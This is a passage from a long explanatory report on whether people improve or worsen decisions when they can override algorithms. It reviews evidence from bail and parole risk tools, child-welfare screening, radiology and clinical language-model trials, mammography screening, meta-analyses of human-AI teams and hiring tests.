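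Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. Overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15% of the average rate. For 69% of judges, choosing at random whom to release would have led to less misconduct, though that figure has a standard error of 14 points. These figures are from the working paper. The abstract of the version published in 2025 gives the same 90% and 10%, and again reports that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

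These numbers can be roughly converted into right and wrong decisions. In every 1,000 cases, the judges released about 830 people, of whom about 132 went on to commit misconduct. If the algorithm had released the same number of people, about 112 would have done so. It would also have needlessly jailed about 20 fewer people, so it would have made about 40 fewer mistakes in all. By this count, giving judges the final say lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points.

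The study also estimated that if the judges had released everyone, 14.7% would have committed misconduct, compared with 15.9% of the people they actually released. Total misconduct would still have risen, because more people would have been free. But the lower rate implies that the people in jail were, on average, no riskier than the people released. The 14.7% is uncertain by about 2 points either way, which is too uncertain to conclude that judges jailed the safer defendants, but there is little evidence that they jailed the more dangerous ones.

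### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues then classed judges as low-skill if they were very likely to do worse than the algorithm, and as high-skill otherwise. The low-skill judges raised misconduct by 3.5 points on average, and the high-skill judges lowered it by 1.5. A judge's record in the first half of their cases predicted their record in the second half fairly well, so the difference was not just luck.

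High-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm equally often and at the same levels of risk. Police work was the only background that made a significant difference, with former officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. Experience, gender, race, party and a law degree did not. The two groups also used the algorithm's own inputs in almost the same way, but they differed in how they used private information, meaning here anything in the file that the algorithm ignored. When the researchers built a "predicted judge" for each group, the high-skill judges did better than their own prediction and the low-skill judges did worse.

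Low-skill judges were harsher on people with no telephone number or with an out-of-state address, neither of which predicts risk well. They were more lenient than high-skill judges towards people with an aggravating factor in their files, such as a threat to a victim, which does predict misconduct. They also reacted to vivid events. After a defendant on pretrial release in another case appeared before them charged with a homicide or similar violent felony, the low-skill judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the high-skill judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, low-skill judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while high-skill judges gave more to mental health, drug use and ability to pay.

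Part of the apparent skill may come from the conditions judges set rather than from how well they predict risk. High-skill judges ordered pretrial supervision and drug or alcohol conditions more often, whereas low-skill judges relied more on cash bail. If supervision or treatment keeps people out of trouble, the high-skill judges' defendants would have behaved better even if those judges were no better at predicting risk, and that would still be a good reason to let them decide.

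The judges in this city also had little chance to learn anything beyond the file. They generally decided before the hearing, which took place by video, lasted less than five minutes and rarely included a prosecutor. Judges who question defendants and hear from both sides might learn more useful information that is not in the file. The researchers found little support for other explanations. They repeated the analysis with only missed court dates, with only violent arrests, and with crimes weighted by the harm they do, and most judges still did worse than the algorithm in each case.

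Elsewhere, judges who usually overrode their risk assessment tool jailed many more people with no visible gain in safety. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that judges who usually follow their tool release more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom do, yet the recidivism rates of the defendants assigned to the two groups are no different.

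### Overrides of offender risk levels

Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in pretrial systems across eight American jurisdictions and found that the officers who fill in the risk tools can sometimes override them, as judges can. In one mid-Atlantic city, officers recommended an override in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of jail.

Agencies that supervise convicted offenders also let assessors raise or lower the risk level a tool assigns before anyone acts on it. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) brought together 21 studies of eight such tools, covering adults and young people. In the studies that reported separately on people whose level had been changed, the tool's original levels had an AUC of 0.674 and the changed levels had an AUC of 0.593. Since guessing would give 0.5, the overrides removed nearly half of the tool's modest predictive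 power for these people.

The AUC fell in the cases where an assessor thought the tool was wrong. If assessors were good at spotting exceptions that the tool missed, it should have risen. Part of the fall may have other causes. Somebody moved to a higher level may get closer supervision, which could prevent an offence and make a sound override look mistaken. And if assessors move most people into the top level, they erase the tool's distinctions among those people, which lowers the AUC even if all of them are dangerous. But neither explanation is a reason to think that overrides improved the predictions.

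There is less evidence on parole boards themselves. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning system in use for predicting crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Boards also consider more than risk, so a study like the one in the mid-Atlantic city would be harder to carry out.

### The randomized trial in Wisconsin

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where the statistician Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran the first randomized trial of a risk tool in a working bail court. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), scores an arrested person on age and roughly eight facts about their criminal history. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signature. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The judge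 saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases and decided without it in the rest.

Randomization gets around part of the selective labels problem. Suppose that in each half, 75 of every 100 people would commit no new crime if released on a signature. The judge releases 50 of them without the PSA and 53 with it, so three fewer people face a needless demand for bail. The researchers can calculate this difference from the records without knowing the total of 75, because that total is the same in both halves.

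Seeing the PSA made little difference. The judge agreed with it about 6 percentage points more often when it was in the file, but still went against it in around 30% of cases, and the judge's decisions were not significantly better or worse. The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone, so the researchers could only calculate limits on its error rate. Even within those limits, the PSA alone would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge did, with or without its advice. The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model now several generations old, and its decisions were also harsher than the judge's.

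In this court, letting the PSA decide instead of the judge would have made things worse for people who posed no danger. The limits were too wide to tell whether it would have increased total errors for all arrestees together, but for non-white arrestees the PSA clearly made more errors than the judge deciding alone. The judge was clearly preferable if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing somebody who commits a new crime. At smaller weights the result was uncertain, and the data did not favor the PSA at any weight. Ben-Michael and colleagues had data from only about 40% of the cases in the trial, and they present the results as an illustration of their method rather than as final conclusions.

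### Why the two bail courts differ

The Wisconsin study evaluates the PSA by its actual recommendations, whereas Angelova and colleagues first adjusted the algorithm's cut-off to match each judge's release rate. To see why this matters, suppose that 25 of 100 arrested people would commit a new crime if released without bail.

| Who decides | People given cash bail | Needless bail | New crimes missed | Total errors |
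|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 30 | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Algorithm, at the judge's rate | 30 | 18 | 13 | 31 |
| Algorithm, at its own stricter cut-off | 45 | 29 | 9 | 38 |

In this made-up example, the algorithm is better than the judge at telling who is risky, but its designers set the cut-off too low. A researcher would conclude that the judge should keep the final say if they compared the judge with the algorithm's recommendations, but would conclude the opposite if they compared the two at the same rate. Both calculations are correct, and the best policy is to change the cut-off. But a county that can't or won't change it is better off with a judge who ignores some of the recommendations.

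A harsh cut-off may not fully explain the Dane County results. A stricter tool should at least miss fewer new crimes, but the researchers found no significant difference there. That could mean the PSA was also poor at ranking these defendants, or only that the limits were too wide to show an improvement. The mid-Atlantic algorithm had an advantage because the city built it for its own defendants, tested it on them and updated it several times. The studies also measure different outcomes, since the main Dane County results count only new crimes, while the mid-Atlantic study includes missed court dates. An agency therefore can't assume that its tool outperforms its judges because another tool did so elsewhere.

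Giving judges a good tool does not guarantee better decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing. In one experiment they describe, ordinary people who received an algorithm's advice predicted defendants' behaviour better than people without it, but significantly worse than the algorithm. However, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that lenient recommendations made bail judges more lenient in borderline cases.

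### Structured professional judgment

Psychologists who assess the risk of violence have developed a method called structured professional judgment, which leaves the final decision to a professional. A tool lists risk factors that research has linked to violence and gives instructions for rating each one. After rating all the factors, the professional decides whether the person's overall risk is low, moderate or high. The tool has no formula for adding up the ratings, so there is no score for the professional to overrule.

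On average, structured professional judgment seems to predict violence about as well as actuarial tools do. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* summarises the main reviews. One covered 68 studies with 25,980 participants and found that the two approaches performed comparably. An earlier survey of 113 studies found the same for the professionals' final ratings. This is important because some researchers add up the item ratings instead, which makes the method actuarial. According to *Assessing Youth Who Sexually Offended*, a few studies have found the final rating more accurate than the sum of the same items, though there are too few such comparisons to be confident.

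A review of 73 samples, which Palo Alto University also describes, found that only 41% of the people whom tools for predicting violent offending classified as high risk later committed a violent offence. Another review found that studies by a tool's designers reported about twice the predictive power that independent studies did.

Risk assessment tools predict offending more accurately than professionals who use no tool. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, pooled 31 studies with 45,673 judgments that compared the two directly. The tools' total scores were more accurate for violent, sexual and general offending, even after allowing for weaknesses in the studies. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, had found serious flaws in 89% of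 the 46 studies of unaided judgment on which this view previously rested. Many of those studies had treated a decision to release somebody as a prediction that the person was safe.

Professionals' final ratings can be as good as actuarial scores overall even if overriding those scores makes predictions much less accurate, because the two findings cover different sets of cases. Reviews of structured judgment average over everybody assessed, and a professional's rating will usually agree with a formula's when both use the same list of factors. Override studies cover only the cases where the two disagreed. If assessors override one case in ten, even a sharp loss of accuracy in those cases would barely change the average for the whole group. Many of the comparisons also involve different tools used on different populations, which could hide a moderate difference either way.

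The order of work may also matter. A professional who must rate every factor before giving an opinion has less chance to fixate on one vivid fact than a judge who reads a finished score and looks for a reason to reject it. This explanation fits the way low-skill judges reacted to violent crimes in other people's cases, but it remains a guess because nobody seems to have tested it by randomly assigning professionals to the two procedures.

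### A faulty score in child welfare

There is some evidence that child-welfare workers use overrides well. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gives its child-abuse hotline staff an algorithmic risk score to help them decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system show wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Workers were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when rejecting it required a supervisor's approval.

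Defenders of human review have this kind of breakdown in mind, and the workers partly compensated for it without knowing about it. They had information that the mid-Atlantic bail judges mostly lacked, because they heard the caller's allegation themselves and could look up the family's history. The study didn't measure whether children were safer than they would have been if a correctly working algorithm had decided alone.

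## Evidence from radiology and medical diagnosis

Like the hotline workers in Allegheny County, doctors often know something about a case that the software doesn't. A radiologist who sees a white patch on a chest X-ray may also read in the notes that the patient has been coughing for a week, which makes pneumonia more likely and cancer less likely. If such notes are useful and an AI reads images well, a radiologist who has both should be more accurate than the AI alone. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested this on 227 professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and revised their analysis in November 2025.

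### Patient notes helped, AI predictions didn't

The radiologists read chest X-rays of past Stanford patients under four conditions: the image alone, the image with the patient's clinical history, the image with an AI's predictions, or all three. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 system trained on about 224,000 X-rays, which gave a probability for each abnormality from the image alone. The radiologists gave their own probabilities and recommended whether to follow up. Sixty-eight of them read the same images both with and without the AI, so the researchers could see how its predictions changed individual radiologists' assessments.

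Agarwal and colleagues defined the correct answers by asking five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital to assess every case, and counted an abnormality as present if the radiologists' average probability was above 50%. The experiment therefore measures agreement with expert opinion on past cases, not patients' health. Medical records would not have been a better standard, because many chest abnormalities have no definitive test, and where one exists, doctors order it mainly for patients whose X-ray already looked suspicious. This is the selective labels problem again.

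The AI alone had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its predictions with a radiologist's own would have reached 0.88. Clinical histories brought the radiologists' probabilities 4% closer to the experts' verdicts, but the AI's predictions brought them no significantly closer on average, with or without the history. The radiologists did pay attention to the predictions, moving their probabilities 18% closer to the AI's and taking slightly longer over each case.

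In the average, gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it predicted a near-zero probability of an abnormality, and when they had been unsure themselves. They did worse when the AI's prediction was uncertain, or when they had been confident that nothing was wrong. Advice doesn't harm someone who weighs it correctly, so the losses must come from how the radiologists used the predictions.

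### Two mistakes in using the AI's evidence

Agarwal and colleagues describe how a radiologist's opinion changes with a formula that economists use for errors in reasoning about probability:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The odds are the chance that the abnormality is present divided by the chance that it is absent. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the abnormality were present than if it were absent. A perfect reasoner has b = d = 1. The radiologists had a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.87, so they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight a perfect reasoner would. The researchers call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

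The advice did harm because radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, when both come from the same image. Underweighting also wastes good advice, but it can't explain the harm by itself, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the truth.

Suppose that 10% of patients have some abnormality, and that a radiologist puts the chance at 20% for a patient with an old scar on the lung. The AI predicts 40%. Among all patients, a prediction of 40% multiplies the odds by 6, from 1:9 to 2:3. But suppose this AI usually predicts 60% for patients with such a scar. Then 40% is mildly reassuring, and the radiologist should lower the estimate below 20%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as new evidence raises it instead. If the AI's weight is 0.26 (and d is 1, for simplicity), the factor of 6 shrinks to 1.6,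 which brings the estimate to about 28%.

The researchers sorted the readings by how this second mistake should affect radiologists. In 25% of readings it should do no harm, and the AI moved radiologists' probabilities 11 percentage points closer to the experts' verdict. In 54% it might make them overreact, and their probabilities moved 3 points further away. In the remaining 21% it should push them in the wrong direction, and their probabilities moved 4 points further away. Weighted by the share of readings in each group, these effects nearly cancel, which is why the AI seemed to make no difference.

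Some of this may improve with practice. The radiologists had seen 50 examples of the AI's output before they started, but hadn't worked with it for months or learned where it tends to go wrong. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. The radiologists in the study performed about as well as those who originally read the images in the hospital.

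Other doctors follow AI advice much more readily. In a 2026 study of ear images, *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians accepted 79% of the AI recommendations that contradicted their first diagnosis, and 96% of the resulting diagnoses were correct. When they rejected a recommendation, they were right only 32% of the time. Professors of otology rejected more recommendations than junior doctors, and were right in 42% of their rejections. But clinicians rejected the AI's recommendation in only 8% of all 1,300 assessments, so these rejections lowered accuracy by no more than 3 points, even if the AI was right whenever the clinician was wrong. This study also used stored images.

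### A person or the AI, but seldom both

Agarwal and colleagues then asked who should read each X-ray, given how radiologists actually behave. The options were the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction, and the choice could depend on that prediction. They assumed that a radiologist's time cost about $10 and the AI's cost nothing. They estimated from the radiologists' own recommendations that a false alarm was half as bad as a missed abnormality.

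When the AI is confident, it performs better alone than a radiologist who has seen its prediction, and it costs less. When it is unsure, radiologists perform better than the AI, but seeing its prediction makes them perform worse, so it is best not to show it to them. Radiologists should therefore see the AI's prediction in only a few cases. For cloudy areas in the lung, a common finding, the AI should decide nearly every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss costs far more, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, mostly without the AI. If radiologists had weighed the evidence correctly, the best arrangement would have used AI-assisted radiologists much more often.

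A ban on AI would rule out this division of cases, as would a law giving a radiologist the final say on every image. But the division was calculated from the experiment's data, and no hospital has tried it in this form. Radiologists may read cases differently if they know they receive only those that are difficult for the AI. CheXpert is also seven years old and had no access to the clinical histories. A system that could also read those would have more of the radiologist's information, which would probably shift more cases to the AI.

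### Advice in real visits

The *JAMA* paper relies on *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025), a study of 461 real visits to a virtual urgent-care clinic. Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital system, ran the clinic with K Health, the company that makes the AI. The AI asked each patient about 25 questions in a text chat, looked at their medical record, and suggested a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A doctor then spoke to the patient by video and decided what to do.

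Four experienced physicians graded the AI's recommendations and the doctors' decisions, and rated 77% of the AI's as optimal, compared with 67% of the doctors'. The AI and the doctor received equal grades in 68% of visits, the AI did better in 21%, and the doctor did better in 11%. The graders considered 2.8% of the AI's recommendations and 4.6% of the doctors' decisions potentially harmful, a difference that could be due to chance.

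Visits for urinary symptoms were a fifth of the total but contributed about two-thirds of the AI's net advantage. In these visits, doctors often failed to order a urine culture for patients with repeated infections. Most visits were for coughs, sore throats and other respiratory complaints, and the AI did better in 16% of these visits and the doctor in 12%. The doctors were better at coping when patients changed their story between the chat and the call, at diagnosing what they could see on video, and at avoiding unnecessary referrals to the emergency department.

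The selection of the 461 visits also favoured the AI. During the month of the study the clinic had 1,023 visits for acute symptoms. Zeltzer and colleagues kept the 733 that involved symptoms on which earlier work had shown the AI to be accurate, and dropped 94 with incomplete records. They then left out 133 in which the AI made no full recommendation because of uncertainty about whether the patient needed emergency care, and 45 that someone other than a physician had handled. The 133 were about a fifth of the visits with complete records, and a wrong decision about emergency care can be among the most dangerous a clinic makes. Withholding a recommendation in uncertain cases is sensible, and close to the division of work that the radiology experiment supports, but the 10-point lead applies only to cases in which the AI made a full recommendation.

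The grading is a more serious concern. The graders could tell which recommendations came from the AI. K Health paid for the study and its employees helped with the grading, although researchers outside the company led the interpretation. In *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, the physician Shahriar points out that in more than half of the visits where doctor and AI differed, the first two graders were far enough apart to need a third, which is a lot of disagreement about simple complaints. UCSF CODEX's *AI shows promise in improving diagnostic and management quality* adds that two reasonable treatments can still count as a disagreement. The highest grade required following guidelines, which probably favours software with built-in guidelines. To create the AI's whole lead, bias would have had to change the grades in the AI's favour in about one visit in ten, which is possible.

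It is also unclear which of the report's two costs the study measures. The doctors had to scroll down to see the AI's advice, and nobody recorded whether they did. If most of them never looked, the 10 points are closer to an accuracy gap than to the cost of giving doctors the final say. The researchers also had no follow-up data, so they measured the quality of advice in real care and can't tell whether following the AI would have made patients healthier.

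### Language models on written cases

An early trial of language models suggested that diagnostic performance is much worse when doctors have the final say. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors up to six written cases based on real patients. Half of the doctors could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

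The trial didn't establish why the doctors gained so little. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes bad prompts, attachment to a first impression and the dismissal of correct suggestions as possible reasons that the trial didn't test. The researchers had refined their own prompt for GPT-4 and gave the model the complete case, whereas the doctors had to work out what to ask. Many of them may never have seen an answer as good as the one that scored 92%.

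*A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison*, a synthesis of 83 studies that was dismissed in the *JAMA* paper as out of date, found that AI averaged 52% accuracy, about 16 points below expert doctors. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and more recent systems have done much better on hard cases. According to Medical Economics, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 16% for 20 internists who worked on 302 of them. A Microsoft system was right about four times as often as doctors on 56 difficult cases, though the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. These results suggest that the accuracy gap has widened, but because they compare AI alone with doctors alone on written cases, they don't show how much of the gap doctors would close if they saw the AI's answer.

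### Presenting the same advice better

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether doctors would do better if the advice came in a different form. They kept GPT-4 and the written cases from the earlier trial, but gave the model instructions for working with a doctor. The doctor and the AI each analysed the case. The AI then produced a table of both sets of diagnoses, with their points of agreement and disagreement and a short criticism of each diagnosis. The doctor could discuss the table with the AI before giving a final answer.

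The 70 doctors scored 85% if they saw the AI's analysis before making their own, and 82% if they made their own first. Doctors without AI scored 75%. The AI alone averaged 87%, not significantly more than either group of doctors who used it. The table below lists these results with those of the earlier trial and of *AI-Based EMG Reporting*, a randomized trial in which an AI wrote reports on electrical tests of nerves and muscles. The scores are out of 100 on each trial's own scale, and those of Goh and colleagues are medians.

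| Trial | AI alone | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | Accuracy gap | Cost of the final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 92 | 74 | 76 | 18 points | 16 points |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 87 | 75 | 85 | 12 points | 2 points |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 87 | 75 | 82 | 12 points | 5 points |
| *AI-Based EMG Reporting* | 70 | 94 | 94 | −24 points | −24 points |

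In the last of these trials, the AI was much less accurate than the doctors, whose accuracy did not fall when they used it. Letting the AI decide would have caused many more errors, which requiring a doctor's decision would have prevented.

Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the earlier trial to how their system collaborates with doctors, since GPT-4 alone did no better than before. That is plausible, and it would mean that poor design caused much of the 16-point shortfall. But 39% of the doctors in the later trial used language models every week, compared with 16% in the earlier one, so practice may also account for part of the gain. The score for doctors without AI came from the first answers of the group that consulted the AI second, so some of that group's improvement could come from looking at a case twice.

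The order of work also affected the AI. When it received the doctor's opinion first, its supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when it went first. An AI that repeats the doctor's diagnoses loses the advantage of making different mistakes. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first also scored 9 points higher on the parts that matter most for treatment, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Among doctors who answered first, scores on those parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they consulted the AI.

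A separate trial gave 92 doctors written cases about treatment decisions rather than diagnosis. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case. According to Medical Economics, doctors with the chatbot did as well as the chatbot alone. In simulated primary-care consultations, doctors with a real-time AI assistant had the correct diagnosis among their first three 75% of the time, compared with 65% without it (*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*). This comparison supports giving doctors the assistant, but it doesn't show whether they should be able to overrule it.

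Lam, Calvo Latorre and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors and AI models could improve each other's diagnoses, as HealthManagement's *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* reports. Five AI models and a group of resident doctors separately diagnosed 35 complex cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. The residents became more accurate after seeing the best model's list of possible diagnoses. The models also improved when the researchers gave them lists that combined several residents' ideas, but a single resident's list sometimes helped a model and sometimes made it worse. When doctors advise the models in this way, the AI makes the final decision, so the result, like that of the Max Planck study, supports asking doctors for their opinions but not giving them the final say.

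### The overall pattern in clinical studies

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed data from 52 clinical studies. AI often made clinicians more accurate, but the two together rarely did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Clinicians also gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they made up their minds first, which fits the small advantage of going second in the GPT-4 trial. One would expect this where the AI is more accurate, because a doctor who hasn't committed to an answer finds it easier to accept a better one. The same openness is a weakness when the AI is wrong, as it was for the clinicians misled by biased predictions.

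The pooled evidence on language models specifically is still limited. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies published by June 2025. In the two that reported overall scores for diagnosis or treatment, doctors with a model scored on average about 5 points higher than doctors without one. But the next study's result would probably fall anywhere from 32 points worse to 41 points better, so the average is almost useless for predicting the effect in a particular hospital. In studies that also tested the model alone, doctors who used it did not always outperform it. Models improved the quality of written notes, but between 26% and 36% of the notes contained factual errors.

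Hardly any of this research tracked patient outcomes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, found that most of the studies reported benefits from combining people and AI, but that they usually measured performance on a task over a short period. Better performance on a task doesn't always lead to better outcomes for patients, as the trial in Kenyan clinics showed.

### Breast-cancer screening

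Screening trials come closer to measuring patients' health, because researchers can count the cancers that appear after a clear mammogram. The largest randomized trial, MASAI, assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software estimated each woman's risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked by the software.

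Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and did 44% fewer readings. False alarms were about equally common in both groups. *The Lancet* published the final results in January 2026. They cover cancers diagnosed between screenings, which tend to be more dangerous. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed with reasonable confidence that AI-supported screening was no worse.

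Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed in the interval before the next screening. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms in that time. Finding them sooner may spare some women harsher treatment, but a few might never have caused harm, and the trial hasn't shown whether fewer women die.

The MASAI trial is the best evidence that doctors and AI work well together in practice, and a strong argument against banning AI from screening. It had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't measure how much giving radiologists the final say helps or harms. Part of the benefit also came from letting software decide how many people look at each image, which radiologists used to decide by default.

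Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, did test the AI as the only first reader. Karin Dembrower and colleagues (2023) had two radiologists and an AI independently read the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of the three saw something suspicious, radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman. The two radiologists' readings led to 250 cancer diagnoses. The AI's readings alone would have led to 246, and the AI's together with one radiologist's to 261. Using only the AI for the first reading, which is close to what New York's hospital chief proposed, would therefore have found 4 fewer cancers than using two radiologists and 15 fewer than using the AI with one radiologist. Whether those 15 diagnoses justify having a radiologist read more than 55,000 mammograms depends on what an earlier diagnosis is worth to the women and what else the radiologist could have done with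 the time.

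## Results across other tasks, and why human overrides lower accuracy

Besides decisions in courts and clinics, researchers have studied volunteers working with algorithms to predict house prices, classify images and write code. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of the AI alone, people alone and the two together. The results are in Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations.

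| Experiments | People with AI, compared with | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| All | people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| AI better than people | AI alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| AI better than people | people alone | 0.74 | 0.63 to 0.85 |
| People better than AI | people alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

The third and fourth rows are the relevant ones for mandates that apply where an algorithm is more accurate. The best-known figure, −0.23, mixes tasks at which the AI was better with tasks at which people were better. People made the final decision in nearly all of these experiments, so 0.54 is roughly the loss in accuracy from giving them the final say. Adding the 0.74 that people gained from the advice gives a gap of about 1.3 standard deviations between the algorithm and people working alone. Advice closed a little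 under three-fifths of that gap, and the rest is the loss from giving people the final say. If the standard deviation were 10 percentage points, the final say would lower accuracy by about 5 points, out of a gap of 13. These sums are rough, because averages pooled over many experiments don't have to add up exactly.

The comparison with "the better of the two" is also slightly biased against people working with AI. When the AI and the people are about equally good, whichever scored higher in an experiment was probably a little lucky, which raises the score the combination has to beat. This can't explain much of a loss as large as 0.54, but it could account for some of the 0.23.

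### How much the results vary

About 98% of the variation among the effect sizes reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital or court. The average varies only between −0.28 and −0.19 when any single experiment or paper is left out. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign that journals had favoured one kind of result on this comparison. They did find such signs for the comparison with people alone, so the 0.64 may be too high.

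The type of task explains part of the variation. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27. When they created something, such as text or an image, the pair did better by 0.19, but that gain is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. Most decisions that mandates cover, such as whether to jail a defendant or recall a patient, are choices between fixed options.

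Results also depended heavily on whether the human or the AI was better alone. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* reports that Thomas Malone, one of the researchers, thinks people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. He may be right, but the same pattern would appear if people simply favored their own opinion, because that does little harm when they are the better judge and much more when they are the worse one. The nurse who gave 80% of the weight to their own prediction of hospital stays did worse than the algorithm alone, even with unrelated errors. If the nurse were typically off by 3 days and the algorithm by 4, the same weights would give an error of 2.5 days, which is better than either alone. In both situations, the nurse has no idea which cases call for trusting the algorithm.

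### Newer AI

The AI systems in these experiments are old, and there was some reason to hope that the losses would disappear with better ones. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

The losses have not disappeared so far. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and code experiments on generative AI, almost none of which were in their earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, with an interval of 0.18 to 0.52. The 0.35 comes from 54 experiments, because most of the 420 papers never tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without eight outlying experiments. The agents may have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 at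 each stage. The analysis also included only peer-reviewed work, so even the newest experiments probably used models well behind the best ones of late 2026.

The most encouraging recent result comes from *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), which analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, and GPT-4o alone 71%. Talking to GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 points, which would put them near 80% and above the model. Llama 3.1 8B, which scored only 39% alone, still raised people's accuracy by 16 points. People also improved on questions that the model couldn't answer alone, so they can't just have been copying its answers.

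Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an older dataset, in which 1,621 people received AI advice with an explanation but couldn't reply to it. On every question the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. People with the advice achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain available to someone who always knew whether to believe the AI or themselves.

So conversation may help people catch errors, perhaps because they can ask the AI to justify a step or try again. Part of the gain could also come from the AI's extra attempts, and an AI that spent as long checking its own work would be harder to beat. Many of the tools that mandates apply to, such as bail scores, also can't answer questions about their advice.

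### Managers who hired against a test

Hiring is useful for studying overrides because employers can follow up the people they hire. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms hiring for a low-skilled service job similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred. The main outcome was how long workers stayed, because new workers spent their first weeks in paid training and half of those who left did so within 99 days.

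The figures here come from the 2017 version of the paper, in which introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about 25%. Managers differed in how often they made exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant over a green one from the same pool. Managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher had hires who stayed for 6% to 7% less time. The test also helped much less at locations where managers made many exceptions.

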